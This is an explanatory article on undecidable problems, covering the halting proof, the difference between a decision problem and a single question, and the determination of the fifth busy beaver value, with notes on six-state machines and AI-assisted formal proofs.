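# Undecidable problems and solvable instances

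## What an undecidable problem is, and what that says about a single question

In logic and computer science, a decision problem is an infinite collection of yes-or-no questions of one form. "Is n a prime number?", asked of every whole number n, is a decision problem, and "Is 91 a prime number?" is one instance of it. A decision problem is undecidable when no single algorithm, or fixed step-by-step procedure, answers every instance correctly in finite time. Primality is decidable because trial division by the smaller numbers settles any case. The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, whose instances are the questions "Does program P halt (eventually stop running) on input x?" for all programs P and all inputs x.

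In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing separately gave the first proofs that certain general problems of mathematics have no algorithm. Their results underlie much of the theory of computing, and people cite them in arguments about software testing, the reach of mathematics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of questions, and it means that no single method answers all of them. People who cite the results often treat it as a property of particular questions. But it does not imply that some one program neither halts nor fails to halt, or that nobody could ever find out which it does.

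### The halting problem and the machines behind it

Proving that no algorithm can do a job requires an exact definition of an algorithm. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, arrived at one by considering a person calculating on squared paper, who takes in only a few symbols at a glance, has finitely many states of mind, and changes one symbol at a time. A very simple machine can imitate this person. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and a finite table of rules. At each step it scans one square. Its current state and the contents of that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

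Church's *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936) had already defined calculability in a way that looks quite unlike Turing's. In an appendix, Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. This agreement is one reason logicians accept what they now call the Church–Turing thesis, which proposes that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that follows a fixed procedure. The thesis equates an informal idea with a formal one, so it is not a theorem, and Turing conceded that all arguments for it are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

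Turing also wrote each machine's table as a string of letters and then as a single number, so that one machine's description can be another's input. He gave the full table of a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine and imitates it step by step, as an ordinary computer does when it runs a program. Questions about programs then become questions about strings or numbers, and one can ask whether an algorithm can answer them.

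Some of these questions about programs are decidable. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter essay for programmers, gives the example "does machine M finish on input x within ten steps?" An algorithm can answer this by simulating ten steps and checking whether M has finished. If the limit is 10^100 steps instead, the problem is still decidable but infeasible, because the simulation would take too long. With no limit, simulation can confirm that a program halts but not that it runs for ever. If a program P halts on x, the simulation will eventually show it. If P runs for ever, so does the simulation, and someone watching it never learns that P will not halt. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm confirms every yes instance but may run for ever on no instances.

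In *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944), the logician Emil Post worked out how confirming every yes instance of a problem relates to deciding it. He treated a decision problem as a set of whole numbers, the codes of its yes instances. If one algorithm confirms every yes instance and another confirms every no instance, alternating their steps on the same question decides the problem, because exactly one of them must eventually give an answer. Running a program confirms every case in which it halts, so because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program runs for ever.

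In practice people write partial deciders, programs that answer yes, no or "unknown" and are never wrong when they answer yes or no. A crude one for halting simulates P on x for a million steps. If P finishes in that time, the answer is yes. If the machine returns to exactly the same state as before, tape included, the answer is no, because it will repeat the same steps forever. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Programmers can add better tests to reduce the set of cases that get "unknown", but they can never eliminate it.

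### The halting proof

Suppose that someone claims to have written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns an answer, "true" if program p halts on input x and "false" if it runs for ever. Anyone could then write a second program around it:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

This program takes the text of a program p, uses `halts` to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code. We now run `contrary` on its own text.

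If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns "true", then `contrary` enters its loop and runs forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns "false", then `contrary` stops, so that answer is wrong too. Because `halts` can return only these two answers, it cannot exist as claimed. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds, for any algorithm, an input on which that algorithm must fail. This version follows *The Halting Problem*, a short explanation that has been online since at least August 1999.

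Turing himself proved something slightly different. His machines print the digits of infinite sequences, so a well-behaved one never stops, and he called a machine that prints digits for ever "circle-free". He supposed that a machine could test any description for circle-freeness, and used this tester to build a machine H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tests whether each one codes a circle-free machine. When it finds the first such machine, it prints the first digit of that machine's sequence. When it finds the second, it prints the second digit of that machine's sequence, and so on. Each stage ends after finitely many steps, so H is circle-free. But H eventually reaches its own code number. To print the next digit, it must work out that digit of its own sequence, and its only instruction for doing so is to work out that same digit. It never prints another digit, so H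 is not circle-free, and the tester cannot exist. From this he derived that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints the symbol 0, which is close to the modern halting problem.

### "For every algorithm there is an input"

The proof establishes that for every algorithm there is an instance of the halting problem on which the algorithm fails, either because it gives a wrong answer or because it gives none. The common misreading turns the sentence round and asserts an instance on which every algorithm fails. With A for algorithms and q for instances, the two claims are:

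```
for every A there is a q such that A fails on q     (the theorem)
there is a q such that every A fails on q           (false)
```

The same change of order turns the true statement "for every whole number there is a larger one" into the false statement "there is a whole number larger than every whole number".

The question that defeats a halting tester depends on the tester, because the program `contrary` contains `halts` and its text changes whenever `halts` does. Suppose H1 is an attempt at a halting tester and C1 is the contrary program built on it. H1 fails on the question of whether C1 halts on its own text, but anyone who knows how H1 behaves on that question can work out the answer. If H1 returns "true", C1 loops. If H1 returns "false", C1 stops. If H1 never returns, C1 never gets past its first line and runs for ever. A programmer can therefore write H2, which is H1 with this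 one case corrected. H2 is right about C1 but fails on C2, the contrary program built on H2. The Shape of Code's *So what if it is undecidable or NP!* (2010), a blog post by a working programmer, also notes that the failing inputs may change from algorithm to algorithm.

According to the post, any algorithm for the halting problem fails on at least one case. In fact, it fails on infinitely many. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many halting questions, someone could add a table of the right answers to those questions and have the algorithm check it first, and the combination would decide the halting problem. The post is right that none of this gives a percentage of failing cases. Its advice that teachers should call such failures "extremely rare" is the author's impression, and no theorem or measurement supports it.

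Post proved a theorem about repeatedly repairing an algorithm and finding that it still fails. He considered statements of the form "the number n is in the set that procedure B generates". Given any algorithm that lists only false statements of this kind, he could use its text to construct another false statement that it will never list. If that statement is added, the same construction gives another one missing from the longer list. He concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". He also pointed out that the construction is certain to produce a new false statement only if the original list contains no true ones. No general method exists for checking that.

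### One question, two programs

The second claim in the display above is false for an almost embarrassingly simple reason. Take any single question, say whether program P halts on input x, and consider two programs:

```
Program A:  print "yes"
Program B:  print "no"
```

P either halts on x or it does not, so one of the two programs immediately prints the right answer. So every instance has an algorithm that answers it correctly. The same argument works for any finite set of yes-or-no questions. Three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so if we write eight programs that each store one combination, one of them is right about all three. For n questions, one of 2^n such programs is right. Post likewise stated that any finite set of numbers is decidable, because one can compare a given number with each member.

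He cautioned in a footnote that only the existence of the algorithm is at issue here, and that whether anyone can find out what the members of the set are "is a question for a theory of proof". The two-program argument doesn't show whether A or B is the right program. It also makes "decidable" a useless word for a single question, since every single question would qualify, however hard. People facing such a question want a proof that the answer is yes or that it is no, or good evidence if they can't get a proof.

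An algorithm can exist before anyone knows what it is, as an example of Church's shows. He considered the problem of determining, for a given whole number n, whether there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with x^n + y^n = z^n. He noted that the demand for a calculable method is essential, and that "without it the problem becomes trivial". Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s established that there are no solutions for any n above 2, so a correct algorithm is to answer yes if n is 1 or 2, and no otherwise. That algorithm was already correct in 1936, but nobody could have proved it then.

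The halting problem has instances that are just as hard as any open question in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. The following program looks for a counterexample:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

The test in the second line is decidable, because only finitely many pairs of smaller numbers add up to a given n and an algorithm can check each pair for primality. The program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping only if an even number fails. It therefore halts if Goldbach's conjecture is false and runs for ever if the conjecture is true. "Does this program halt?" is a single instance of the halting problem, and the undecidability of the problem gives no information about that instance. One of the two programs "print yes" and "print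 no" answers it correctly. If a counterexample exists, running the program long enough will find it. If none exists, running the program cannot establish that, because each even number that passes adds only a little evidence and infinitely many remain. A proof of the conjecture would establish that the program runs for ever.

The four-line program also makes it less surprising that no general halting algorithm exists. Running such an algorithm on it would settle Goldbach's conjecture without any new idea about prime numbers. The algorithm would also settle any other conjecture that a search for counterexamples could refute. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* offers this as an intuitive argument for Turing's result: "It's too powerful, so we should expect it to be impossible."

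### The misreading in circulation

"It is absolutely possible to tell if many programs will halt or not," according to the same newsletter essay, which corrects the common mistake that "it's impossible to tell if a program will halt before running it." A program without loops or calls to itself halts. A program that counts down from its input to zero halts on every whole number. By restricting how loops may be written, one can define entire classes of programs that all halt. For a programmer, according to the essay, undecidability means that finding out whether a given program has some property will take time and thought, and may fail. The same goes for almost any semantic property, meaning one that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, because Rice's theorem extends the undecidability result to these properties.

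The Shape of Code reports the error in a more practical setting. It describes repeatedly hearing "… but it is undecidable" from colleagues discussing how to solve a problem, who often added that the problem was not worth attempting. Undecidability rules out a tool that gives a correct answer for every possible program. A tool built for one company only has to be right about that company's programs, and nothing in Turing's proof prevents that.

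*The Halting Problem* defines its terms and gives the proof correctly, but it introduces undecidable problems as "questions for which there is no definable solution". The page defines a problem as a question asked of varying inputs, but a reader who forgets this will picture a single question without an answer. "Definable" is also the wrong word. Turing's paper defines an infinite sequence, δ, whose nth digit is 1 if n codes a circle-free machine and 0 if it does not. He gave it as an example of something definable that no machine computes.

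Turing did not take his theorem to rule out solving individual cases, though others have since read it that way. He thought it possible that people could calculate any given number of digits of δ, "but not by a uniform process", and that they would need an essentially new method each time they had gone far enough. In a footnote he added that, although no general process can tell which numbers code circle-free machines, "it is often possible to show that certain classes of numbers are satisfactory", meaning that they code such machines. He qualified the first remark with "so far as we know at present". The table argument shows that some program prints the first thousand digits of δ, so he must have meant that people might be able to work the digits out and know that they were right. His theorem does not settle whether they always could.

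### Two senses of "undecidable"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "undecidable", which has two meanings in logic, as Wikipedia's *Undecidable problem* explains. In computability theory, a decision problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers all its instances. In the study of axiom systems, a single statement is undecidable if the given axioms neither prove nor refute it. Many authors prefer "independent" for the second sense, which avoids the ambiguity. Independence is relative to the axioms, so a statement independent of one system may be provable in another.

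The second sense goes back to the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that systems such as *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's axiomatic basis for mathematics, contain statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within them. Turing warned readers that his own theorem was "quite different from the well-known results of Gödel". He was addressing the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", which the mathematician David Hilbert and his collaborators had made famous in the 1920s. It calls for a method that determines, for any formula of a certain basic system of logic, whether the formula is provable in that system. Turing proved that no such general method exists, whereas Gödel's result concerned particular statements.

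Turing explained how the two results are connected. If, contrary to Gödel's finding, the system proved either the formula or its negation for every formula, a machine could list all proofs until it found one of the two, and the *Entscheidungsproblem* would have a solution. The same reasoning works for the halting problem. Take any system of axioms that proves only true statements and whose proofs a machine can list. If the system settled every halting question, listing its proofs would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So every such system leaves open whether some program halts. Which program that is depends on the system, since someone can add the true answer about it as a new axiom, and the enlarged system then settles it but leaves some other program open. Like the two-program argument, this gives no way to find the answer, because one must already know which answer to add.

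In the 1930s, the word "problem" could mean either a single question or a request for a general method, and the two senses were easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* traces how Hilbert professed, from his Paris lecture of 1900 onwards, that every mathematical problem is solvable, and how he repeated in 1930 that "there is no such thing as an unsolvable problem". Taken literally, this is a belief about each problem individually. Hilbert's school also hoped for a single mechanical procedure that would settle all of them, which his colleague Heinrich Behmann compared to the philosophers' stone. Hilbert's belief could be true even if no such procedure existed. In 1936 Church put the words "An Unsolvable Problem" in his title, and Turing wrote that the *Entscheidungsproblem* "can have no solution". Both meant that no general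 method exists, which ruled out the universal procedure but did not contradict the belief that each problem can be solved.

"Undecidable" has also been used in different ways. In 1927 John von Neumann wrote that "it is generally undecidable whether a given normal formula is provable or not". This was a conjecture about the general question, and he admitted he had no idea how to prove it. In 1931 Gödel used the same German word in the title of his paper, but for individual statements. Post kept the two uses apart in 1944 by calling decision problems "recursively unsolvable" and a proposition "undecidable in this logic", always specifying the logic. Later writers dropped the qualifier and applied "undecidable" to decision problems as well. The meaning of "solvable" varies too. Wikipedia lists it as a synonym for "semi-decidable", and under that convention the halting problem is both solvable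 and undecidable.

A third notion, the absolutely undecidable proposition, comes closest to what people have in mind when they misread the halting theorem. Post wondered whether there might be one. According to a letter to the review Inference, it would be a single proposition that mathematicians can never establish or refute by any means, whereas his other results concern families of propositions that no single mechanical procedure covers. Philosophers disagree about whether absolutely undecidable propositions exist, and even about what it would mean to establish a theorem "by any means". The halting proof does not supply an example, since somebody else can often answer the hard question it constructs for a tester just by watching the tester.

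Turing returned to the subject around 1940 in a letter to Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose lectures had introduced him to the *Entscheidungsproblem*. He argued that one can imagine different machines that allow different sets of proofs, and choose a suitable one for the purpose. He rejected the idea that mathematics is about one fixed machine on which people check proofs, in which case "we simply have to get used to the technique of this machine" and accept that some problems will never get an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Turing's view as the mainstream one in computer science today, where programmers use many algorithms for different parts of logic. Several of those algorithms are older than Turing's theorem. Leopold Löwenheim had a decision method for formulas in which every predicate applies to one thing at a time, as in "x is even", and Paul Bernays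 and Moses Schönfinkel published one in 1928 for formulas with at most two variables.

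## How all 181 million five-state busy beaver machines were settled

No single algorithm answers every halting question, but people can settle whether each machine of one small size halts, then move on to the next size. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into the Busy Beaver game. It uses Turing machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape filled with 0s. The busy beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting, leaving out those that run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes Radó's aim as presenting very simple functions that no algorithm computes.

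A machine halts when its table has no rule for its current state and the symbol under its head, and by convention this failed attempt counts as a step. A one-state machine either has no rule for reading 0 and halts at its first step, or moves to another 0 in the same state and continues in that direction forever, so S(1) = 1. By 1983 mathematicians had also shown that S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107.

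An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. To find out whether an n-state machine halts on an all-0 tape, one could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it had not stopped by then, it never would, because no n-state machine that halts takes longer. The method would also work for other inputs, since a few extra states can write any desired input before the main computation begins. A computable upper bound on S would work just as well, so S must exceed every computable function for some n.

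The theorem doesn't settle whether any particular value can be found. Finding S(5) means answering a finite list of halting questions, but nobody knew in advance how hard they would be. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so proving the value of S(25) would in effect require settling the conjecture. A five-state machine might have encoded a similar problem.

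In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, compared with 134,467 for the machine that won a 1983 competition in Dortmund. So S(5) is at least 47,176,870. To prove that it is exactly this number, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts.

### Building the tables rule by rule

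The table of a five-state machine has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. An entry is either empty or gives a symbol to write (two choices), a direction (two) and a next state (five), which makes 21 possibilities. There are therefore 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Most are redundant, because many contain rules that the machine never uses, and many others differ only in the names of the states.

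Tree normal form, which Allen Brady introduced in his doctoral thesis in the 1960s, avoids this redundancy by filling in a rule only when a machine needs it. The enumeration starts by running a machine with an empty rule table. The machine immediately needs a rule for state A reading 0, so the enumeration creates one new machine for each possible rule and runs each of them. Whenever a machine reaches another empty entry, the enumeration branches again in the same way. If a machine never reaches another empty entry, its branch ends. The enumeration introduces new states in a fixed order, so no machine reappears with its states renamed. The first move is always to the right, because mirror-image machines behave alike.

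Here is a very small machine that appears in this tree:

```
            reading 0                      reading 1
state A     write 1, go right, state B     (no rule: halt)
state B     write 1, go left, state B      write 0, go left, state A
```

The enumeration reaches it by supplying the rule for A reading 0, then the rule for B reading 0, then the rule for B reading 1. After that the machine never needs a new rule, as its first steps suggest. The head is in brackets and all squares not shown hold 0:

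```
start      0   0  [0]  0   0     state A
step 1     0   0   1  [0]  0     state B
step 2     0   0  [1]  1   0     state B
step 3     0  [0]  0   1   0     state A
step 4     0   1  [0]  1   0     state B
step 5     0  [1]  1   1   0     state B
step 6    [0]  0   1   1   0     state A
```

In the five-state game, this one machine stands for all 21^7 (about 1.8 billion) tables that share its three rules, whatever their other seven entries. Grouping tables this way reduces 16.7 trillion tables to 181,385,789 machines. Nobody could have known that number beforehand. Building the tree requires finding out whether each machine ever reaches an empty entry, which is the halting question, so the enumeration and the solution had to proceed together.

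### Loops

Each machine in the tree went through a series of partial deciders, programs that answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". If one answered "unknown", the machine went to the next. The decider that settled the most machines looks for loops. Some machines return to exactly the same configuration (state, head position and tape) and so repeat for ever. More often, a machine repeats the same pattern of moves while shifting along the tape. The small machine above, for example, returns to state A every three steps, one square further left, with only 0s ahead of it.

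The loop detector runs a machine for a limited number of steps and records the state and the symbol read at each step. For the small machine, the record is A0, B0, B1, A0, B0, B1 and so on. If a stretch of this record occurs twice in a row, and both occurrences begin with the head at the furthest point it has yet reached on the same side of the tape, the machine will repeat that stretch forever. The tape beyond that point holds only 0s, so nothing there can disrupt the pattern.

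This test settled 175,373,810 of the 181,385,789 machines, including almost all of those that halt, since the program runs every machine anyway and detects when one stops. More than 99.99 per cent of the halting machines stopped within 4,100 steps.

### Enclosing a machine in a larger set

The remaining machines were mostly ones that never halt and never repeat. To prove that such a machine runs for ever, one could try to describe exactly which configurations it passes through and observe that none of them is a halting one. An exact description is often very complicated, though. The method behind nearly all the remaining deciders, called closed tape language, uses a larger set that is easier to describe. If a set of configurations meets three conditions, the machine never halts:

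1. The set contains the starting configuration.
2. Whenever a configuration is in the set, the one that follows it is in the set too.
3. The set contains no halting configuration.

The machine starts inside the set, no step can take it out, and no configuration in the set is halting. The proof still works if the set also contains configurations that the machine never reaches.

For the small machine, three shapes of configuration are enough:

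```
shape 1    state A on a 0, with another 0 directly to its right
shape 2    state B on a 0, with a 1 directly to its left
shape 3    state B on a 1
```

In every shape, the rest of the tape is all 0s to the left and may hold anything to the right. The starting configuration has shape 1. From shape 1, the machine writes a 1 and moves right onto a 0 in state B, which is shape 2. From shape 2, it writes a 1 and moves left onto the other 1, still in state B, which is shape 3. From shape 3, it writes a 0 and moves left onto a 0 in state A, with the new 0 directly to its right, which is shape 1 again. The machine can halt only in state A on a 1, and none of the shapes allows that, so it runs for ever.

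The three shapes don't describe the block of 1s that builds up on the right, and they allow tapes that the machine never produces, such as one with 1s and 0s alternating far to the right. Leaving out this detail keeps the check short. The loop detector would have settled this machine anyway, but the same argument works for machines whose tapes never fall into a repeating pattern.

A computer can also find such a set without help. The most successful program for this tracks only a small window of tape around the head. With a window of three squares, 0 [A0] 0 means that the machine is in state A on a 0, with a 0 on either side. This is the starting window. The first rule moves the head right and into state B, with a 1 to its left and a new square in view on the right. So far only 0s can be out there, so the next window is 1 [B0] 0. The rule for that window moves the head left, giving 0 [B1]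 1, and the next move gives 0 [A0] 0 again. That last move left a 1 out of view on the right, so a 1 may come into view on that side later, and the program adds the window 1 [B0] 1. The rule for this window leads to 0 [B1] 1, which is already on the list. The list now has four windows, every move from one of them leads to another on the list, and none has state A on a 1, so the program reports that the machine does not halt.

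Outside the window, the method records what has passed out of view on each side, but not where each symbol lies. With a narrow window, it may therefore allow a halting configuration that the real machine never reaches, and it then returns "unknown". Wider windows preserve more information. The contributors also had the program attach to each square a short history of the states in which the head had visited it. These versions of the method settled 6,005,142 machines, which Blanchard and colleagues report as 99.89 per cent of the non-halting machines that the loop detector had left over.

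Other programs described their sets differently. One assumed that a block of symbols repeated several times in a row might repeat any number of times. Another used a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that reads a string of symbols once from left to right and accepts or rejects it. For 23 machines, contributors found suitable automata by computer searches, some lasting weeks, or by translating other arguments. The final proof contains these automata, which take very little time to check. For 17 more machines, contributors used automata that also add up numbers as they read, and so can compare quantities on the two sides of the head.

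The whole series, slightly simplified, divides the machines as follows:

| Method | Run for ever | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Windows around the head | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | 23 | 0 |
| Automata with numbers | 17 | 0 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
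| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

Every machine that never halts has a closed set, because the configurations it reaches form one. The difficulty is finding a set with a description that someone can check. A program can check whether the set described by a given finite automaton meets the three conditions for a given machine. If every non-halting machine had a set of this kind, a program could decide the halting problem by alternating between simulating the machine and testing finite automata one after another. Eventually, either the simulation would halt or the program would find an automaton proving that the machine never does. Because the halting problem is undecidable, some non-halting machines must have no closed set that a finite automaton can describe. The same reasoning applies to any other kind of certificate that a program can check.

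Finite automata were enough to settle the four-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues strongly suspect that the 17 machines in the fifth row of the table need something more, because intensive searches found no ordinary automaton for them. They have no proof, but if they are right, the methods that settled S(4) could not have settled S(5), however long they ran.

### Thirteen machines and a proof that runs itself

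The programs could not settle thirteen of the machines, so contributors had to work out what each one does. Five keep three numbers on the tape, each as a row of marks, and preserve a fixed relation between the numbers. They would halt if the relation failed. Five others run two binary counters, one on each side of the tape, and would halt if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment. The last three do not resemble any of the others.

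One machine, Skelet #1, is an ordinary drifting loop, but the loop begins only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps and takes more than eight billion steps to repeat. No computer could reach that point one step at a time, so contributors used a simulator that takes many steps at once. Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). It would halt if the counters fell out of sync, which never happens. Skelet #17, the last to be settled, keeps a growing list of whole numbers. It would halt if the first two were 0 and all the rest were even. The formal proof that this never happens is almost 7,000 lines long.

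Skelet is the pseudonym of the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Georgiev. In 2003 he published a program that he claimed left only 43 five-state machines unsettled. The claim was hard to confirm because the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. But his judgement held up well, as all thirteen stubborn machines were either among his 43 or among those he had marked as easy to prove by hand.

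Earlier results had raised similar doubts. In his 1983 proof that S(4) = 107, Brady settled the last machines by inspecting their printouts until he was satisfied that they would never stop. S(5) involved far more machines, so a mistake would have been much easier to make. The group that solved the problem met through bbchallenge.org, a website that the computer scientist Tristan Stérin set up in 2022. Most of the contributors had no academic post. The group at first planned to have a second person rewrite each program independently and to require a written proof that it was correct.

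A contributor known only as mxdys then assembled a complete proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks formal proofs step by step. For twelve of the thirteen stubborn machines, mxdys reused Coq proofs by two other contributors, Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen. The complete proof contains the enumeration and the partial deciders as programs, and proofs that their "halts" and "does not halt" answers are always correct. Coq runs these programs on all the machines while it checks the theorem, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The proof appeared in stages from the spring of 2024, first with 82 machines missing, then with only Skelet #17 missing. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, date its completion to July 2024.

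A reader can check the result without following the arguments about individual machines, but must trust Coq and read a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. The proof uses one axiom beyond Coq's basic rules, which says that two functions are equal if they give equal results everywhere. Mathematicians accept this axiom without dispute. The same proof confirms S(4) = 107 without relying on printouts. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that in July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the S(5) proof into Lean, another proof assistant. The translation was complete by 25 July, so the result no longer depends on the correctness of Coq alone.

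### What Radó and Brady predicted

In 1963 Radó wrote of the four-state values that "the situation seems to be entirely hopeless at present". Even for three states, he saw no evidence that any known approach would work, with or without fast computers and elaborate programs. He and his student Shen Lin later proved that S(3) = 21, and Brady determined S(4) twenty years after Radó's remark.

Although Radó had introduced the function as an example of something no algorithm computes, he based his pessimism on the methods available in 1963 and limited his remark to the present. He did not foresee how quickly better methods would come. Lin found a way to recognise drifting loops, and Brady found tree normal form. These two ideas and their successors cover the large majority of machines at every size that anyone has settled.

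In 1990, soon after Marxen and Buntrock found their machine, Brady made a stronger prediction: "It will never be proved" that S(5) = 47,176,870. He had settled the four-state case himself and knew the difficulties well. Blanchard and colleagues quote the prediction without a reason, so it is unclear whether he had undecidability in mind. If he did, the inference was mistaken, because the undecidability theorem would still hold if S(5) were easy to determine. To support his prediction, he would have needed a particular five-state machine whose behaviour raised a question that no one knew how to attack. In 1990 nobody could rule out that such a machine existed, and Blanchard and colleagues call it surprising, and lucky, that there is none.

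*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* predicts that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). The prediction is partly a joke about the history of such forecasts, but the paper can point to particular six-state machines to support it, which Brady does not do in the passage the paper quotes.

### Six states

Machines with six states bring two new difficulties. One is that halting machines can run for too long to simulate directly. The current record-holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. In this notation, 2↑↑4 is a tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), which equals 65,536. The number 2↑↑65,536 is a tower of 65,536 twos, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2↑↑65,536 twos. To show that the machine halts, people had to prove general rules about its behaviour, of the form "a tape with a row of n marks becomes, many steps later, a tape with this longer row", and then apply those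 rules instead of the individual steps. Five-state machines didn't pose this difficulty, because every one that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can simulate very quickly.

The second difficulty is that some machines carry out calculations that resemble famous open problems in number theory. Contributors call such a machine a cryptid. The best known is Antihydra, which they identified in June 2024. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down when the result is not a whole number. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. Seven of these ten numbers are even and three are odd. Antihydra halts if at some stage the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

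There is a good argument, though not a proof, that Antihydra never halts. Its progress can be tracked with a balance that goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd number. Antihydra halts if the balance ever falls below zero. If even and odd numbers turned up at random, like heads and tails, the balance would rise on average. Let p be the probability that it ever falls to one below its present level. With probability 1/2 this happens at the next number. Otherwise the balance goes up by 2 and must then fall by 3, which has probability p³. So p = 1/2 + p³/2, whose solution between 0 and 1 is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The probability of ever falling by k levels is p^k. Blanchard and colleagues put Antihydra's chance of ever halting at p to the power 1,073,720,885, which corresponds to a balance that has already climbed above a billion. Written as a decimal, that probability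 has more than 224 million zeros after the point.

However, the sequence is not random, because each number follows from the one before, and nobody has proved that odd and even numbers stay close to balanced. The difficulty is similar to that of the Collatz conjecture, also unproven, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1 always leads to 1. Arguments from probability can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues mention that poor models have predicted that machines were certain to halt when those machines provably run for ever.

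According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, arguments of this kind suggest that some cryptids halt after an enormous time, and one machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting. A cryptid that halts might set a new record, so finding S(6) requires settling both the cryptids that probably halt and those that probably do not.

The label "cryptid" reflects a judgement about difficulty and has no exact definition. Another six-state machine repeatedly transforms a pair of numbers (a, b), starting with (1, 2). If a is at least b, the next pair is (a − b, 4b + 2). If a is smaller, it is (2a + 1, b − a). The first few pairs are (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 18), and the machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. Blanchard and colleagues listed it among the cryptids in 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki, contributors no longer counted it as one by August 2026, although it was still unsolved,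 and they were debating whether a cryptid must involve an apparently random process like Antihydra's. No one has proved that any of these machines is impossible to settle using the usual axioms of mathematics, and a new idea may be all that is needed to settle them.

### The shrinking list

The six-state enumeration contains about 33 billion machines, and contributors have settled nearly all of them. BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,458,704 unresolved machines in May 2023, 3,571 in March 2025 and 1,214 at the end of February 2026. On 30 October 2026 there were 608. This figure counts machines as one when the answer for one is known to give the answer for another. Counted separately, there were 1,303. Most of the settled machines have proofs in Rocq.

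AI systems have contributed to the recent part of this decline. In an early test reported by Blanchard and colleagues, AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas of the S(4) proof. In August 2026 mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 six-state machines. At the time of the wiki's report, two had passed review and 18 were awaiting it. The same model had produced 32 other Rocq proofs and had helped to find settings for existing deciders that settled ten more machines. In September the list shrank from 964 machines to 797. In an issue they had not finished, BusyBeaverWiki's editors name the increasing use of AI solvers as a large factor, but they do not break down the solved machines by method.

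For the related game with two states and five symbols, contributors used GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI system that writes formal proofs, to settle 22 of the remaining machines in Lean in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November mxdys confirmed all 22 in Rocq, which left 37 unsettled. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a reader can rely on a language model's checked proof without trusting the model, provided it proves the right statement.

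Antihydra is still unsolved, and S(6) cannot be known until someone settles it. Faster computers and more careful searching can still shorten the list of unsettled six-state machines, but settling Antihydra requires progress in number theory. The game has needed harder mathematics as the number of states has grown. Loop detection and finite automata were enough for four states, but for five, contributors needed automata that count and thirteen separate arguments, one of them about Fibonacci numbers.

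The halting problem is undecidable, so no fixed collection of methods is enough for every n. Otherwise, a program could decide the problem by applying them all in turn. Any given set of methods will therefore fail on some machine at some size. The theorem does not identify that size or rule out finding a new method that works. The obstacles can also differ in kind. A machine like Antihydra may need a new idea within ordinary mathematics. For some much larger machines, logicians have shown that, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, no proof from those axioms can establish whether the machine halts.

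## A Turing machine whose halting standard set theory cannot settle

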